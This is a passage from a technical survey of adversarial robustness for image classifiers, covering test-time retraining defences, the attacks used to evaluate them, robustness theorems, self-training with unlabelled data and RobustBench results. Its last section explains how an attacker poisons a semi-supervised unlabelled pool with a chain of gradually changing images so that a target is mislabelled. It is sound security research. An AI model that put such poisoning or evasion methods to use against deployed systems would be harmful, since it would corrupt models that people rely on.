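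The run without the extra loss or the option to decline nearly repeats TADV. It used the same kind of network and ten rounds of GMSA, but trained for 40 epochs instead of 110. It reached 51.6%, 2.5 points below the original. Palumbo and colleagues report 44.8% for a single adversarially trained network under AutoAttack, so the gain over a single network falls from 8.8 points to 6.8. All five researchers behind TADV also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check.

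### One ensemble for every batch

TADV's training does not use the test batch, so in the notation of the one-round game, Γ(F, D, U′) becomes Γ(D, r), where r stands for the defender's random choices. Changing a test image therefore has no effect on the trained parameters, and the second term of the attacker's gradient, which FPA and GMSA leave out, is exactly zero. The attacker has no bilevel problem to solve, and the only remaining difficulty is not knowing r.

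A network that the defender trained earlier and kept secret would protect a single batch just as well as one trained after the batch arrived. The 54.1% figure is therefore the accuracy of a secret adversarially trained network on images that an attacker crafted against ten others of the same kind. But retraining for every batch replaces the secret network, so an attacker can't use the answers to one batch to prepare the next.

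Carlini and colleagues accept a secret of this sort only if the defender can easily replace it. Replacing a network is not easy, because one run of TADV's training takes at least 33 million gradient passes by the earlier estimate. That is 3,300 passes per image for a batch of 10,000, and about 260,000 for a batch of 128. These figures are for a small network. To compete with the most robust fixed CIFAR-10 models, which keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, TADV would probably have to retrain a much larger one.

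The attacker doesn't need to retrain for every batch. Against TADV, the ten training runs in GMSA no longer have to run in sequence, so the attacker can train all ten networks in parallel before any batch exists and reuse them against every batch. By the eleventh batch, the defender has done more training than the attacker. For each further batch of 10,000 images, the attacker needs only to run the search, which takes 10 million gradient passes for 100 PGD steps against ten networks. The defender uses more than three times as much compute on the same batch.

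Reuse also makes larger ensembles practical. Training a hundred networks once would take about 3.3 billion passes, as many as the defender needs for a hundred batches. Reuse is harder to justify against ATRM, because its training does depend on the batch. But if the dependence is as weak as the FPA result suggests, an old ensemble may work nearly as well as a new one.

### How much of the gain is real

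Let p(x′) be the share of retrained networks that classify an altered image x′ correctly, counted over all the random choices the defender might make. For each photograph, the attacker's best option is the altered version with the lowest p. TADV's true robust accuracy is the average of these values:

average over the test images of [ min over allowed x′ of p(x′) ]

An attacker with enough networks could estimate p closely. The attacker would then not know only which network the defender happens to draw, and this protects a photograph only if no single altered version of it fools nearly all the networks.

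The formula also gives TADV a lower bound on robustness that RMC lacks. An attacker who knew which network the defender had drawn could choose the worst image for that network, and would do at least as well as one who didn't know. TADV is therefore at least as robust as the average network it trains. Its true robust accuracy lies between that of a single network, which is about 45% under AutoAttack, and the measured 54.1%. It is unclear how much of the 8.8-point gain would survive a better attack.

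Part of the gain probably comes from the unequal attacks. The baseline faced the full AutoAttack with direct access to its parameters. Chen and colleagues attacked TADV using PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and a single random start. On several of their adversarially trained networks, they ran both attacks, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.5 points more than PGD on CIFAR-10, and by 2.7 and 5.8 points more on MNIST. If a stronger search took as much off TADV, the gain would fall to six or seven points on CIFAR-10 and to between two and five on MNIST. Their results on transferred AutoAttack images don't show what a stronger search would do. TADV scored 72.1% on those images, probably because AutoAttack returns many photographs unchanged.

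The size of the ensemble also matters. PGD images from one network left TADV with 59.1% accuracy, and GMSA-AVG, which targets up to ten, left 54.1%. FPA did no better than plain PGD, as expected, because against TADV it amounts to ten separate attacks on single networks. Two measurements are too few to tell where the decline ends. If the remaining gap to the limit shrinks in proportion to the number of networks, a hundred would give 53.6%. If every tenfold increase removes another five points, a hundred would give about 49%, and most of the gain would be gone. The re-run by Palumbo and colleagues also used ten rounds, so it doesn't help decide between these two possibilities.

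GMSA-MIN did worse than GMSA-AVG against TADV, which fits the formula for p. GMSA-MIN concentrates on the network that an image affects least. If an image can fool seven networks out of ten but never the other three, GMSA-MIN wastes effort on those three, and the attacker would do better to make sure of fooling the seven. Averaging is closer to the right objective, but research on randomised ensembles shows that it can still fail badly.

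### What randomised ensembles show about hidden randomness

In a randomised ensemble, the defender trains a small set of networks and draws one at random for each prediction. The attacker knows every network and the probability of drawing it, but not which one is drawn. TADV resembles an ensemble with unlimited members, of which the attacker can see only a sample.

Pinot and colleagues used game theory in 2020 to argue that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any fixed one. Their defence adversarially trains one network, then trains a second on images crafted to fool the first. They reported gains of about 15 points over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) that these gains came from a weak evaluation.

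Pinot and colleagues had run PGD on the expected loss, meaning the loss of each network weighted by its probability. This is EoT with an exact average in place of a sampled one, and it looks like the correct way to attack a random choice. But the average loss is not the average number of mistakes. Suppose that the defender draws each of two networks half the time, and that a network misclassifies an image when its loss is above 0.7. The losses are invented:

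| Altered version | Loss on network 1 | Loss on network 2 | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 100% |

PGD selects B, which has the higher average loss but fools neither network. An evaluator would report that the defence resists the attack, although A defeats it half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that this problem is general to ensembles of linear two-class classifiers. Each PGD step on the expected loss is the same as a step against a single auxiliary classifier, whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights. That classifier may not belong to the ensemble, so PGD can miss an adversarial example.

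Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works on one network at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. It approximates the network's decision boundary by flat surfaces, finds the shortest way across, and picks a step that should cross the boundary if the boundary is close enough. It keeps the step only if the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble doesn't rise. For linear two-class classifiers, they prove that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and all members classify the original input correctly.

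They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 61.1% under PGD on the expected loss but 40.7% under ARC. The first network alone kept 45.7% under PGD, so the ensemble was less robust than its first network. The same happened with four other network types. In every case, the best policy under ARC was to use only the first network.

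Adding ten random restarts to the flawed PGD attack didn't reveal the problem. The ensemble's accuracy was 62.95%, slightly higher than without restarts. The restarts found images with a higher average loss, but the ensemble misclassified fewer of them.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on images crafted against another, so attacks hardly transferred. The randomised ensemble, which chose among the three with equal probability, kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD but only 14.9% under ARC. Fooling only one network on every photograph would have left accuracy at about 67%, so ARC must often have fooled two or all three with the same image.

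This weakens the case for TADV, which rests on the observation that images crafted against ten networks don't transfer well to an eleventh. As the DVERGE result shows, networks can resist each other's adversarial examples and still share others that a better search would find. GMSA-AVG also runs PGD on the average loss of several networks instead of optimising a count of mistakes, and that procedure failed against randomised ensembles.

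The parallel has limits. TADV can't fall below its baseline as Pinot and colleagues' ensemble did, because every network it trains gets full adversarial training, whereas their second network trained only on images that fool the first. ARC also benefits from knowing every member of the ensemble. An image that just crosses the boundaries of the attacker's ten networks may fail against an eleventh, so part of ARC's advantage could disappear against TADV. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that a variant, ARC-R, evaluates randomised ensembles on CIFAR-10 better than both ARC and adapted PGD.

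An evaluator could test TADV more severely by training a large ensemble once and holding back some of its networks. The evaluator would use PGD and an attack such as ARC-R to search for images that as many of the remaining networks as possible get wrong, then use the held-back networks to choose among those images. This keeps the attacker from settling on an image that fools only the networks used to craft it. The evaluator would then measure final accuracy on several newly trained networks. Repeating this with ensembles of 10, 30 and 100 networks would show whether accuracy levels off near 54% or keeps falling towards 45%.

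## Proofs of robustness for transductive learning, with and without rejection

A stronger attack might lower TADV's measured accuracy of 54.1%, but finding out requires training large ensembles of networks. A proof of robustness would make this search unnecessary, because it would cover every input the attacker could send. Several theorems guarantee robustness for defenders who train after the test inputs arrive, but so far none gives a useful guarantee for a deep network on photographs. Each relies on an assumption that such networks don't meet or that nobody can check.

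### An ideal defender loses nothing by moving last

Suppose an attacker can send version A or version B of a photograph, and a defender can choose between two models. Model 1 gets only A wrong, and model 2 gets only B wrong. If the defender chooses first, the attacker sends whichever version the chosen model gets wrong. If the defender chooses after seeing the photograph, there is always a model that gets it right.

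Chen and colleagues give the general form of this argument, which follows from the max-min inequality:

average over V of [ max over V′ of min over F of L(F, V′) ] ≤ min over F of the average over V of [ max over V′ of L(F, V′) ]

The defender picks a new model F for each attacked batch V′ on the left side, but must use one model for all batches on the right. The left side can't be larger than the right, because a defender who moves last can always pick the model used on the right. The same holds for algorithms, since an adaptation procedure can ignore the test inputs and return a model trained in the usual way.

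This doesn't protect defences that use the test inputs badly. RMC, for example, made adversarially trained networks less robust. The argument also assumes that the defender picks the model with the lowest loss on the *true* labels, which a real defender doesn't have. Chen and colleagues point out that the left side is zero for a sufficiently flexible class of models, because for any attacked batch, some model in the class labels it perfectly. Deep networks can fit almost any labelling, but this doesn't help the defender, who can't tell the network with the right labels from those with wrong ones.

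### A separation theorem with a gap

The max-min argument shows only that moving last can't hurt. In the same 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues try to prove that it can help a great deal. They construct a two-class problem in which every algorithm that trains a fixed model has an error of at least (1 − ν)/2 under attack, where ν is a small number. That is close to the error of random guessing. An algorithm that adapts to the test input supposedly has an error of at most ν.

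Each input is a list of d numbers equal to y·μ plus random noise, where the label y is +1 or −1 and μ is an unknown list of numbers of typical size 1. The noise in each number is much larger, with a standard deviation of roughly d^(1/4), and there are few training examples, so the defender can estimate μ only poorly. The attacker may change each number by at most ε. Along the direction that a linear classifier learns from so little data, these changes can add up to about ε√d, while the useful signal is only about as large as the noise in one number. When d is large, the attacker's changes therefore outweigh the signal and can make the classifier give the wrong label.

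The adaptive defender receives a single test input x′ and proceeds as follows:

1. Before the attack, train a linear classifier on part of the labelled data and set the rest aside.
2. When x′ arrives, make two copies of the classifier. Tilt one towards x′ until it labels x′ as +1 by a wide margin, and tilt the other away until it labels x′ as −1 by a wide margin.
3. Test both copies on the labelled data set aside in step 1, and use the one that makes fewer mistakes.

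If the true label is +1, x′ contains μ, so tilting the classifier towards x′ brings it slightly closer to μ and improves it on other data, while tilting it away makes it worse. In effect, the defender tries both labels for the test input and keeps the one that agrees better with the labelled examples.

The proof treats the held-out examples as a fair test of the two copies, which requires x′ to be independent of those examples. But in the game that Chen and colleagues define, the attacker knows the entire training set and can therefore choose x′ so that these examples favour the wrong copy.

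The gap can't be closed for this attacker. A predictor that carries out steps 2 and 3 on whatever input it receives makes no random choices, so the training data determine its label for every possible input. That makes it a fixed model, and by the first half of the theorem, an attacker who knows it can defeat it almost half the time. This contradicts the second half, so the second half can hold only if the attacker doesn't know the examples set aside.

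The advantage then comes from a secret, as with TADV, and not from moving last. A developer could keep some labelled photographs secret, but the theorem also assumes Gaussian data and linear classifiers, and nobody has verified that anything similar holds for deep networks. Chen and colleagues leave the extension to a broader class of problems for future work.

### Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's guarantee for whole batches

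The conversion into a fixed model works because there is only one test input. It fails when the defender trains on a batch, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) explain in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*. A guarantee for a batch limits the average error, so it allows a few wrong answers. An attacker facing a converted predictor could concentrate on making one particular image one of the few it gets wrong. Training on batches might therefore be easier than training a robust fixed model.

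The result depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can divide three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but can't divide any four points in all sixteen ways.

The defender has n labelled training images and receives n test images. Montasser and colleagues' learner looks for any classifier h in the class that meets two conditions:

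- For every training image, h gives the correct label to everything within the budget ε.
- For every test image received, h gives a single label to everything within ε. It doesn't matter which label.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test images that h gets wrong is then at most

(VC · log(2n) + log(1/δ)) / n

This holds for any change the attacker makes to the test images within the budget. It also holds if the attacker changes the training images, as long as their labels stay correct.

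The attacker has moved each test image by at most ε, so the clean original lies in the region where h gives only one label. Therefore h gives the attacked image the same label as the clean one. A classifier that fits all the training images will seldom mislabel clean test images, which come from the same distribution, provided the class of classifiers it is chosen from isn't too flexible.

The best bound known to Montasser and colleagues for fixed models has 2^VC in place of VC. With a VC dimension of 10, 10,000 training images, δ = 1% and base-2 logarithms, the transductive bound is about 1.5%. The bound for fixed models, ignoring constants, is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. But both bounds are upper limits on the error, and a fixed model may do much better than its known bound, so the comparison doesn't prove that retraining is necessary.

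In return, the theorem needs a stronger assumption about the data. The region around an attacked image extends up to 2ε from the clean original. To guarantee that a suitable h exists whatever the attacker sends, Montasser and colleagues assume that some classifier in the class is correct on everything within 2ε of every clean image. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, that classifier would need 100% robust accuracy at 16/255. The best fixed networks reach about 75% at 8/255.

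A second version of the theorem drops the assumption of a perfect classifier. If OPT is the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves at budget 2ε, the learner's error is at most

2 · OPT + a term of order √(VC/n)

If OPT is 50% or more, the bound is empty. Nobody knows its value for deep networks at 16/255.

The flexibility of deep networks is another obstacle. With 50,000 training images and as many test images, the perfect-classifier version guarantees an error of 5% only if the VC dimension is no more than about 150, and networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters have a far higher VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues also give a tighter version that counts only labellings the class can produce robustly, but nobody has computed that quantity for a deep network. Finally, the learner has to be certain that h gives a single label throughout each region, but adversarial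 training only searches for exceptions with PGD and may miss some.

Montasser and colleagues nevertheless suggest a practical version, which trains the network adversarially on the labelled images and also trains it to give stable predictions around the unlabelled test images. The second part is essentially the extra loss that Palumbo and colleagues tested, which made no difference on CIFAR-10 when the network could not reject inputs.

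### URejectron, a learner that may decline to answer

The guarantees above apply only to small changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the attacker to replace test inputs with anything. In exchange, the learner may reject an input, meaning it declines to answer.

Suppose the positive inputs form an interval on the number line and all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The training data then contain no information about the label of an input at 5. A learner that must always answer could be wrong on a whole batch of such inputs, but one that may decline to answer can reject them all. It will rarely reject clean inputs by doing so, because they hardly ever lie there. The learner needs to see the batch to find out which regions to reject. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, no earlier guarantee existed for arbitrary test inputs, even in a case as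 simple as intervals on a line.

A learner that rejects everything never gives a wrong answer, so they measure two kinds of failure:

- **Error:** the share of the inputs received that the learner accepts and labels wrongly.
- **Rejection:** the share of the *clean* test inputs that the learner would reject.

Their theorem states that, with high probability, both shares are below the same small limit whatever the attacker sends, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the method. The limit shrinks roughly like √(VC · log n / n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. Ignoring constants, it is around 12% for a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 training examples.

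Goldwasser and colleagues call the method Rejectron, and they call a variant that works without labels URejectron. The implementation of URejectron trains a classifier on the labelled data and a second network, the discriminator, to tell training inputs from test inputs. It rejects any input that the discriminator classifies as a test input. This should reject an attacker's unusual inputs and accept most clean test inputs, which look just like training inputs.

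The proof requires that the true labelling belong to a class of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, and that some procedure can find the classifier in that class that makes the fewest mistakes on any given data. Deep networks are too flexible for the resulting bound to be useful, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the classifier with the fewest mistakes.

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues tested URejectron with a ResNet-18 on an equal mix of normal and adversarial images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs. URejectron worked as intended against adversarial images made with PGD, but failed against the CW attack, Carlini and Wagner's method of looking for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Many of the CW images looked almost identical to clean ones, got past the discriminator and caused large errors. Both attacks were ordinary transfer attacks,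 so the attacker defeated URejectron without simulating its training.

URejectron also rejected harmless images. When Chen and colleagues slightly brightened normal photographs, the classifier still labelled them correctly, but the discriminator rejected them all. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits rejections only for clean inputs from the original distribution. But a car's camera records traffic signs in all kinds of light, so a system that rejects images whenever the light changes would be of little use.

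Palumbo and colleagues later attacked URejectron with a version of GMSA aimed at both networks. URejectron kept 72.1% robust accuracy on MNIST and 14.5% on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, its best setting never rejected anything. With other settings, it rejected nearly all inputs and its robust accuracy was close to zero.

### Converting detectors into classifiers and back

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that declining to answer is closer in difficulty to answering correctly than it seems, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a detector, meaning a model that may decline, is robust at budget ε. It accepts clean images and labels them correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels any image within ε of a clean one. One can then build a classifier that always answers and is robust at ε/2.

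Given an attacked image, this classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and therefore at most ε from the clean original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label must be correct.

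Nobody could run such a search on real photographs, because a CIFAR-10 image has up to 9^3072 altered versions within 4/255. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so it works as a check on published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, the results are probably wrong. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed.

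The reverse conversion is more practical. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a point within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. Deep learning can only approximate this rule, because a PGD search may miss such a point.

### A theorem with a smaller budget condition

In *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2024), Palumbo and colleagues combine this second conversion with Montasser and colleagues' learner. Their main theorem covers binary classification and assumes that some classifier in the class is correct on everything within 2ε/3 of every clean image, where Montasser and colleagues needed 2ε. For a budget of 8/255, the requirement falls from 16/255 to about 5.3/255. These figures come from the 2023 preprint. The error bound is the same as before, but the learner may now reject altered images without penalty.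 Rejecting a clean image still counts as an error.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see on a number line. Let the budget be 3, and let the attacker move a clean input from 0 to 3. Suppose that h gives the correct label to everything within 1 of the point a third of the way along, at 1, so it is correct from 0 to 2. The defender rejects the input it receives if h gives more than one label within 1 of it, from 2 to 4. If the defender accepts, h gives a single label from 2 to 4. That label is correct at 2, so it is also correct at 3.

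The defender sees only the input at 3 and doesn't know where the clean input or the intermediate point lies. The learner therefore has to allow for every possible position of the intermediate point, so it needs an h that gives a single label everywhere from 0 to 6. The theorem assumes only that some classifier is correct from −2 to 2. If the other class begins at 2.5, the hypothesis class may contain no classifier that both fits the training data and gives a single label from 0 to 6, in which case the learner returns nothing.

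Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may not find a model, although the guarantee holds for any model it does find. The learner would be certain to find one if some classifier were correct within 2ε, but the theorem was supposed to relax that condition. Because the attacker chooses the inputs, it may be able to deliberately prevent the learner from finding a model, and the theorem doesn't cover what the defender should do then.

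The table compares the bounds for the case where a perfect classifier exists, leaving out constants. It follows a summary by Palumbo and colleagues.

| Setting | Budget at which a perfect classifier must exist | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, always answers | ε | (2^VC · log n + log(1/δ)) / n |
| Fixed model, may decline | ε, with declined altered images counted as correct | (2^VC* · log n + log(1/δ)) / n |
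| Transductive, always answers (Montasser and colleagues) | 2ε | (VC · log n + log(1/δ)) / n |
| Transductive, may decline (Goldwasser and colleagues) | ε | √(VC · log n / n) + log(1/δ) / n |
| Transductive, may decline (Palumbo and colleagues) | 2ε/3, if the learner finds a model | (VC · log n + log(1/δ)) / n |

VC* is the VC dimension of a related class that describes when a classifier that can decline to answer makes an error. Palumbo and colleagues also prove this bound for fixed models, to show that rejection without the test batch doesn't remove the exponential term from the known bounds.

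The two-thirds condition is easier for deep networks to satisfy than Montasser and colleagues' condition, but no known network satisfies it on CIFAR-10. None classifies every image correctly at 5.3/255, or even without an attack. The difficulties with the VC dimension and with checking whole regions also remain.

### The practical defence and the attack on it

Palumbo and colleagues used the theorem as a guide for a defence called TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). As in TADV, the defender trains a new network for each test batch, then decides which inputs to reject:

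1. Train adversarially on the labelled images. In the second half of the training, add the extra loss on test images, with 15% of the total weight.
2. For each test image, use PGD to look for a point within a small radius that the network labels differently. Reject the image if the search finds one, and otherwise give the network's label.

The theorem calls for a radius of ε/3, but the experiments used ε/4 because it worked best for fixed models. Robust accuracy changed little with the radius.

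To cause a mistake, an attacker has to find an image that the network labels wrongly and that is also far enough from the decision boundary for the defender to accept it. GMSA's usual loss rewards only the wrong label. Palumbo and colleagues therefore designed another:

loss on the correct label + λ′ · (distance from z to p(z))

Here z is the attacked image and p(z) is the point within the rejection radius where the network's two most likely classes are closest to a tie. If p(z) is at the edge of the radius, the decision boundary probably lies outside the radius, so the defender will accept the image. The attacker recalculates p(z) with ten PGD steps at every step of the attack, but treats it as constant when computing the gradient. Differentiating through the inner search took much more computation and didn't improve the results.

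The attacker can also leave an image unaltered. This is the better choice if the earlier simulated networks reject or misclassify the clean image more often than they fail on the altered one, since rejecting a clean image is an error.

The full attack runs for ten rounds, each with a complete adversarial training run. Counting as before, with all 10,000 test images in one batch, the ten training runs take about 260 million gradient passes. The search takes up to 600 million, because each of its 100 steps contains ten further steps. The total is several hundred times what PGD needs against a fixed model. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need substantial resources. But the defender's training is also too slow for any use that needs quick answers, and it is practical only if the defender can wait for a large batch.

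The table shows TLDR's robust accuracy, in per cent, under different attacks. The first three are transfer attacks on a network that the attacker trained.

| Attack on TLDR | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, usual loss | 99.1 | 79.4 |
| PGD, loss that accounts for rejection | 98.8 | 78.1 |
| AutoAttack | 98.9 | 75.6 |
| GMSA, usual loss | 98.8 | 85.3 |
| GMSA, loss that accounts for rejection | 97.2 | 73.9 |

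On CIFAR-10, GMSA with the usual loss was the weakest attack, although it re-ran the defender's training ten times. An evaluator who simulated the training but overlooked the rejection step would have overestimated robust accuracy by more than 11 points. Transferred AutoAttack images, made without re-running the training or accounting for rejection, came within two points of the best result. This suggests that a better-designed search could still lower the 73.9%.

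The theorem also explains little of this result. Using the test batch, which gives the theorem its linear bound, adds only 1.9 points under GMSA-AVG and 0.6 under GMSA-MIN. Rejection and the fresh network account for nearly all of the rest. Their separate contributions are unclear, because the preprint reports both 63.4% and 45.8% for a fixed adversarially trained network with rejection under the same kind of attack, and doesn't explain the difference.

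### Why scores with rejection need a separate comparison

Palumbo and colleagues compare TLDR's 73.9% with 66.6%, the best robust accuracy they cite from RobustBench, and note that the 66.6% is for a model without retraining or rejection. The two percentages measure different things, because a classifier that always answers gets credit only for correct labels, while TLDR also gets credit for every altered image it rejects.

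TLDR rejected 20.8% of the CIFAR-10 images in this test. If all the rejected images were altered, it labelled only 53.1% of the batch correctly, about the same as TADV, which never rejects an image. The share would be somewhat higher if some were clean, because rejecting a clean image counts as an error. The best fixed models now label about 75% correctly under AutoAttack without rejecting images or retraining, although they are much larger networks.

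On MNIST, a fixed adversarially trained network with rejection scored 96.8% robust accuracy, but under attack it rejected 85.2% of the images. This may be acceptable if a person can review the rejected images. Otherwise, an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working has largely succeeded.

Tramèr's conversion offers a fairer comparison. A detector with 73.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 corresponds to a classifier without rejection that has about the same robust accuracy at 4/255. Palumbo and colleagues put the highest plausible value at 79%, so TLDR's result is plausible by this check. However, Tramèr proved the conversion for fixed detectors, and TLDR's network changes with the batch, so passing is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed model.

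## Unlabelled data used before deployment

TLDR and the other transductive defences train on the inputs they have to classify. A developer can instead collect unlabelled images, train on them and freeze the model before any attacker acts. An evaluator can then treat it like any other fixed model, however many images it was trained on, unless the attacker could have added images to the developer's collection.

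### Robust self-training

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and labels are expensive. In 2019, two groups independently found that most of the extra data doesn't need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their method robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
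2. Use this classifier to label 500,000 further images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on all 550,000 images, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for such images and kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten. They left out images that closely resembled the test set.

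Wrong pseudo-labels do less harm than one might expect. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, explain this by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack ≤ error on clean images + share of images whose predicted label an attacker can change

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified about 87% of clean images correctly and 46% under attack. It therefore got about 13% wrong without any attack, and attacks caused errors on about another 41%. Reducing the errors caused by attacks means keeping predictions stable around natural images, which doesn't require labels.

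Uesato and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the pseudo-labels with random wrong ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 20% of the labels were wrong, and it fell by less than ten points when half were wrong. They also tried using weaker classifiers, whose mistakes follow a pattern, in step 1. Robust accuracy again hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%. With ordinary training on such labels, clean accuracy fell by almost 0.8 points for each additional point of error.

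Both groups also prove a result for a two-class problem like the one in Chen and colleagues' separation theorem, where each input is x = y·μ + noise. The final classifier in Carmon and colleagues' version is the average of the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label ỹ:

θ = (1/n) · Σ ỹᵢxᵢ = [ (1/n) · Σ ỹᵢyᵢ ] · μ + (1/n) · Σ ỹᵢ · noiseᵢ

If the first classifier is right two-thirds of the time, the bracket is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The wrong labels shrink the useful signal to a third of its size, but the noise averages out as n grows, so θ still points almost exactly along μ when n is large. With enough unlabelled inputs, the error under attack is at most 0.1%, although no algorithm given only the labelled inputs could do much better than guessing. The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the unlabelled inputs and that they come from the same source as the labelled ones.

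The robustness comes from the adversarial training in step 3. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images for ordinary self-training, the network had 96.4% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

### How these models fared under later attacks

An attacker who alters test images after this training can't affect the model's parameters, so PGD on the finished network attacks the real target.

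Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack they could find. RobustBench has since run AutoAttack, which didn't exist at the time, on their network and the three they compared it with.

| Model | Robust accuracy in Carmon and colleagues' comparison | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training, 500,000 unlabelled images | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet | 57.4 | 54.9 |
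| TRADES, labelled data only | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, labelled data only | 45.8 | 44.0 |

AutoAttack lowered each of these figures by 1.8 to 3 points without changing their order. RMC, by contrast, lost more than 80 points when Chen and colleagues re-ran its updates.

The result for Uesato and colleagues' best network held up even better. They reported 56.3% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowers this only to 56.0%. They had measured it with MultiTargeted, an unusually strong version of PGD, and checked for misleading gradients with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

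That stronger attack also changed their view of how much the unlabelled images helped. With the same type of network as TRADES, 200,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack but by only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted. Most of the remaining improvement came from a much deeper network. Carmon and colleagues' gain over TRADES, however, was still 6.4 points under AutoAttack.

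The choice of images may explain part of the difference. When Uesato and colleagues increased their collection from 200,000 to 500,000 images, accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. They attribute the drop to images that didn't belong to any of the ten classes. They had ranked images with an ordinary ten-class classifier, which has no output for images outside those classes.

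Training on the test images can still produce a fixed model. Carmon and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Zhai and colleagues that added the unlabelled test set to the training data. The usual attacks apply if the attacker alters the test images only after that training; otherwise, the defence is transductive.

### Generated images and the current record

Developers have since largely replaced collected images with generated ones. The five RobustBench entries in the table all use the same large network, WideResNet-70-16. Their training methods differ too, so the images don't account for all of the improvement.

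| Extra training images | Year | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.1 |
| Additional real images | 2020 | 65.9 |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 64.2 |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 66.1 |
| 50 million generated, with a better diffusion model | 2023 | 70.7 |

The quality of the generator seems to matter as much as the number of images, since 50 million images from a better generator helped more than 100 million from an earlier one.

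In April 2026, the best result on the CIFAR-10 list was 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) achieved it with a still larger network, trained with 300 million generated images. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust models on the list, all dating from 2018 to 2024.

Gains in robust accuracy may stop well below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with the size of the network and the dataset but levels off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images also fool people, so the original label may no longer be correct.

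Bunzel reports 75.28% for the most robust model, which is the AutoAttack accuracy of the 73.71% network with MeanSparse, a component added after training. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy under any known attack, which is 73.10% for MeanSparse. The table compares, in per cent, three such additions with the networks they build on.

| Addition | Base network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
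|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the record network | 73.7 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.1 | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| SODEF, on a 2021 network | 66.6 | 71.3 | 64.2 |

All three appeared to help under AutoAttack but did harm under an attack designed for them. For MeanSparse, that attack was APGD with BPDA; for SODEF, it was AutoAttack combined with APGD images transferred from the base network. An evaluator of a fixed model therefore avoids repeated training but must still adapt the attack to unusual components. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites adaptive evaluations for this reason.

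### Poisoning the unlabelled pool

So far the attacker could alter only test images. But 80 Million Tiny Images came from web searches without human review, and anyone can put pictures on the web. An attacker who posts images there before the developer collects the dataset can poison the training data.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied what such an attacker can do to semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The attacker picks one image and a wrong label, and wants the trained network to give that label to the unaltered image at test time.

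Modern semi-supervised methods predict labels for the unlabelled images during training, then train on the high-confidence predictions. With each round, labels spread from labelled images to similar unlabelled ones. Carlini's attack exploits this by adding a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from a correctly labelled example of the attacker's chosen class into the target image. The network labels the first few correctly, then gives the same label to the next ones, and eventually to the target. In one run, this took about 80 epochs.

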